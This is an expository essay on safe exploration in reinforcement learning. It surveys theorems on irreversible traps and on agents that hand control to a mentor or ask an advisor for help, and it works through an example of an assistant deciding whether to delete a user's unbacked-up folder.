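Most theorems about exploration assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so no mistake is final. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show why researchers need some assumption of this kind. In one environment, an agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it gets nothing from then on. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't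 know which environment it is in has to start with one of the actions, and in one of the two environments it then loses about 1,000 in reward over 1,000 steps. If it tosses a coin, it loses about 500 on average in each.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by returning the agent to the start after each episode. Others compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap has no regret, because nothing it could do there would bring more reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind across a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulated game, where dying only ends one episode, but not in surgery or spacecraft control, unless a simulator captures everything that matters.

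### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an explorer when some mistakes are final. The standard they examined, strong asymptotic optimality, sounds modest. It requires that

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history h grows, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(h) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect. Because both values start from h, this standard also treats an agent in a trap as optimal.

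The theorem's one assumption, called No Heaven, is that the true environment never lets the agent settle into near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't reach anything dangerous can do little else.

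To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent has pulled a lever ten times, got nothing and decided never to pull it again. Its experience also fits an environment in which the eleventh pull brings maximal reward forever. In that environment, the agent would stay below the optimum for good. Because the guarantee covers that environment too, the agent has to pull the lever again, and the same reasoning applies after each further pull. It also applies to any sequence of actions in any situation that keeps coming up. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

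An agent that weighs the downsides of a test can stop testing. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though the action might have started giving rewards at step 101.

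Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. An agent learning about goals faces the same problem. If it tests every reward hypothesis by experience, it has to visit the states where those hypotheses differ, whatever the consequences. If it stops early, it may be left with a wrong hypothesis.

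### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor, who could be a person, and learns from what follows. Mentee assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible and to every policy the mentor might have. At each step, it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor took over for one step, for two steps and so on. If Gₘ is the information it expects to gain from m steps, it hands over with a probability of roughly

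β = Σ 1/(m(m + 1)) × min(1, ηGₘ/m)

where η sets how readily it asks. The weights for one, two and three steps are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and all the weights together add up to 1. With η = 0.1, Mentee hands over 20% of the time if it expects to learn 2 bits per step, and 1% of the time if it expects to learn 0.1 bits. (The full rule also uses estimates from recent steps, so that the mentor has a good chance of staying in control for several steps in a row.) When Mentee keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

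As long as the mentor's true policy is among the candidates and rewards in the distant future count for little, the probability of handing over goes to 0 and Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, both with probability 1. The probability of handing over goes to 0 because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and would have to gain an infinite amount of information if it kept expecting to learn a lot. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can predict accurately what both policies earn, and would detect if its own were worse.

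The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 75%. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, because it learned to return to the dispensers. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

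The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but has to avoid whatever the designer is worried about. Cohen and colleagues considered having the mentor watch the agent and forbid dangerous actions instead. This interferes with the agent less and is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But in a complex environment, unfamiliarity alone may keep a person from ever carrying out some long, strange sequence of actions, and the same person may not see the danger when an agent begins it.

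Mentee explores safely, but it may still enter a trap while trying to earn reward, because it wrongly expects something good there. Mentee's guarantee doesn't rule this out. The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap would still satisfy it.

### When to ask, and whom

Kosoy's method closes this gap by restricting which actions the agent may take alone. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how an advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under each remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the advisor act for that step.

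The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take a best action with at least some small probability. In the example with actions a and b, the agent would delegate the first step, see the advisor take a, and learn that a is safe. The second requirement matters when several actions are safe, because the agent has to see the best one before it can adopt it. The advisor can otherwise perform poorly. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor that acts at random meets both requirements, and the agent will learn to do much better.

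The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it takes small calculated risks. Kosoy proves that its regret, as a share of the most it could lose, shrinks towards zero as the agent plans further ahead. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on this share and doubles the bound on the number of delegations, so the agent delegates a much smaller fraction of its steps.

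Kosoy's result requires a finite number of states, so an agent could in principle ask about each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow infinitely many situations and ask only whether the agent can avoid catastrophe. They score each step by the probability of avoiding it and multiply the scores. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so a low average risk per step is not enough.

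Their first result is that if the agent asks questions at a rate that falls to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. In their construction, each wrong step can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

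The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Both results also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe there by taking action a, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. In other words, what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk as one of 3.1 mm. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks if it has never seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar enough situation. It also asks at random now and then to keep the algorithm learning. Over longer and longer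 runs, both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's chance of catastrophe and the mentor's go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent and the mentor start from the same place and follow their own paths, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to the mentor.

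| Method | What the helper must do | How often the agent asks | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore safely, with a policy the agent considers possible | Probability goes to 0 | At least the mentor's expected reward, from the agent's current position |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | A shrinking share of steps | Close to the best possible reward |
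| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Rate goes to 0 | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Rate goes to 0 | Nearly the mentor's average reward |

The rate at which the agent asks questions can fall very slowly. In the 2025 result, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

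The algorithm also has to perfectly measure how similar two situations are, which is a major open problem. In CoinRun, a level with a moved coin looks almost the same as an ordinary one, and Trinh and colleagues' agent mostly asked for help in the wrong places.

Practical work has dealt with milder cases. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they could not get out of on their own, such as after pushing an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one. Their method needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier ones, but it relies on someone being able to put the object back.

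### Goals that differ only where it is dangerous to look

In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, all the hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent learns where the traps are but not what people want. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers both problems, with an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function and an advisor that knows both. This matters because reward hypotheses may agree about every safe state and differ only about an irreversible action.

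Suppose an assistant is tidying a computer and finds an old folder with no backup. Under the first hypothesis, the user wants such folders gone, and deleting it gains 1. Under the second, the folder holds the only copies of family photographs, and deleting it loses 100. The assistant considers the two equally likely, and asking the user loses 1.

| Choice | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Expected value |
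|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder and see | 1 | −100 | −49.5 |
| Ask, then delete only if the user agrees | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the folder alone is slightly better than asking, and asking is far better than trying. The answer is worth 0.5 to the assistant, because half the time it leads to a gain of 1, but asking carries a penalty of 1. Asking becomes the best choice if the penalty is less than 0.5, or if one answer settles what to do with three or more such folders. Otherwise the assistant can leave the question open and forgo only 0.5 on average.

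If a backup of the photographs reduced the loss from 100 to 2, deleting the folder would have an expected value of −0.5, the same as asking, and the assistant would learn just as much. *AquaMend* (2026) describes a method for robots and other embodied agents to recover from mistaken beliefs, in which the agent checks something again only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Its formal analysis assumes that undoing a mistake has a finite cost, which is not true for the folder without a backup.

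The answer also has to be very reliable. Deleting the folder is worthwhile only if the odds for the first hypothesis are better than 100:1. If the user's answers are right 90% of the time, one "yes" moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so deleting the folder would still be worse than leaving it alone. Two independent "yes" answers give 81:1, which is still too low, and three give 729:1, which is high enough. In CoinRun, a 90% reliable answer was good enough to learn from because a mistake lost only one level.

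If the agent can't visit the states where its hypotheses differ, it needs evidence from another source. Someone can describe the danger in advance, but only if they have thought of it. A simulation can show the agent what would happen. Reddy and colleagues, for example, used synthesised trajectories to let an agent learn about a trap it had never entered. This requires an accurate model of places nobody has visited. A person can also judge a proposed plan, but Cohen and colleagues' worry about mentors applies here too, because someone who would never delete the photographs may still approve a long script that deletes them in one of its steps.

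Watching the helper is safer but reveals less about the goal. A user who never deletes the folder may treasure the photographs or may not have got round to deleting them. Under Kosoy's rule, the assistant would leave the folder alone either way, because it has never seen the advisor delete one and, under at least one hypothesis, the advisor never would. The same rule would stop the robot from holding up its card if, under one of its hypotheses, the advisor never does this.

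Plaut and colleagues' 2025 agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behaviour is the same whatever the reward function is. It therefore does nearly as well as the mentor under every reward hypothesis, without finding out which is right. But it cannot discover that the mentor is pursuing the wrong goal, and it is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. Mentee can do better because it observes rewards, so it depends on those rewards being correct.

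Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to make the child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The child can then learn by trial and error which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. The equivalent for an artificial agent would be training in which it can try out goals and recover from its mistakes. Designers would still have to make sure that what it learns about danger holds after training.
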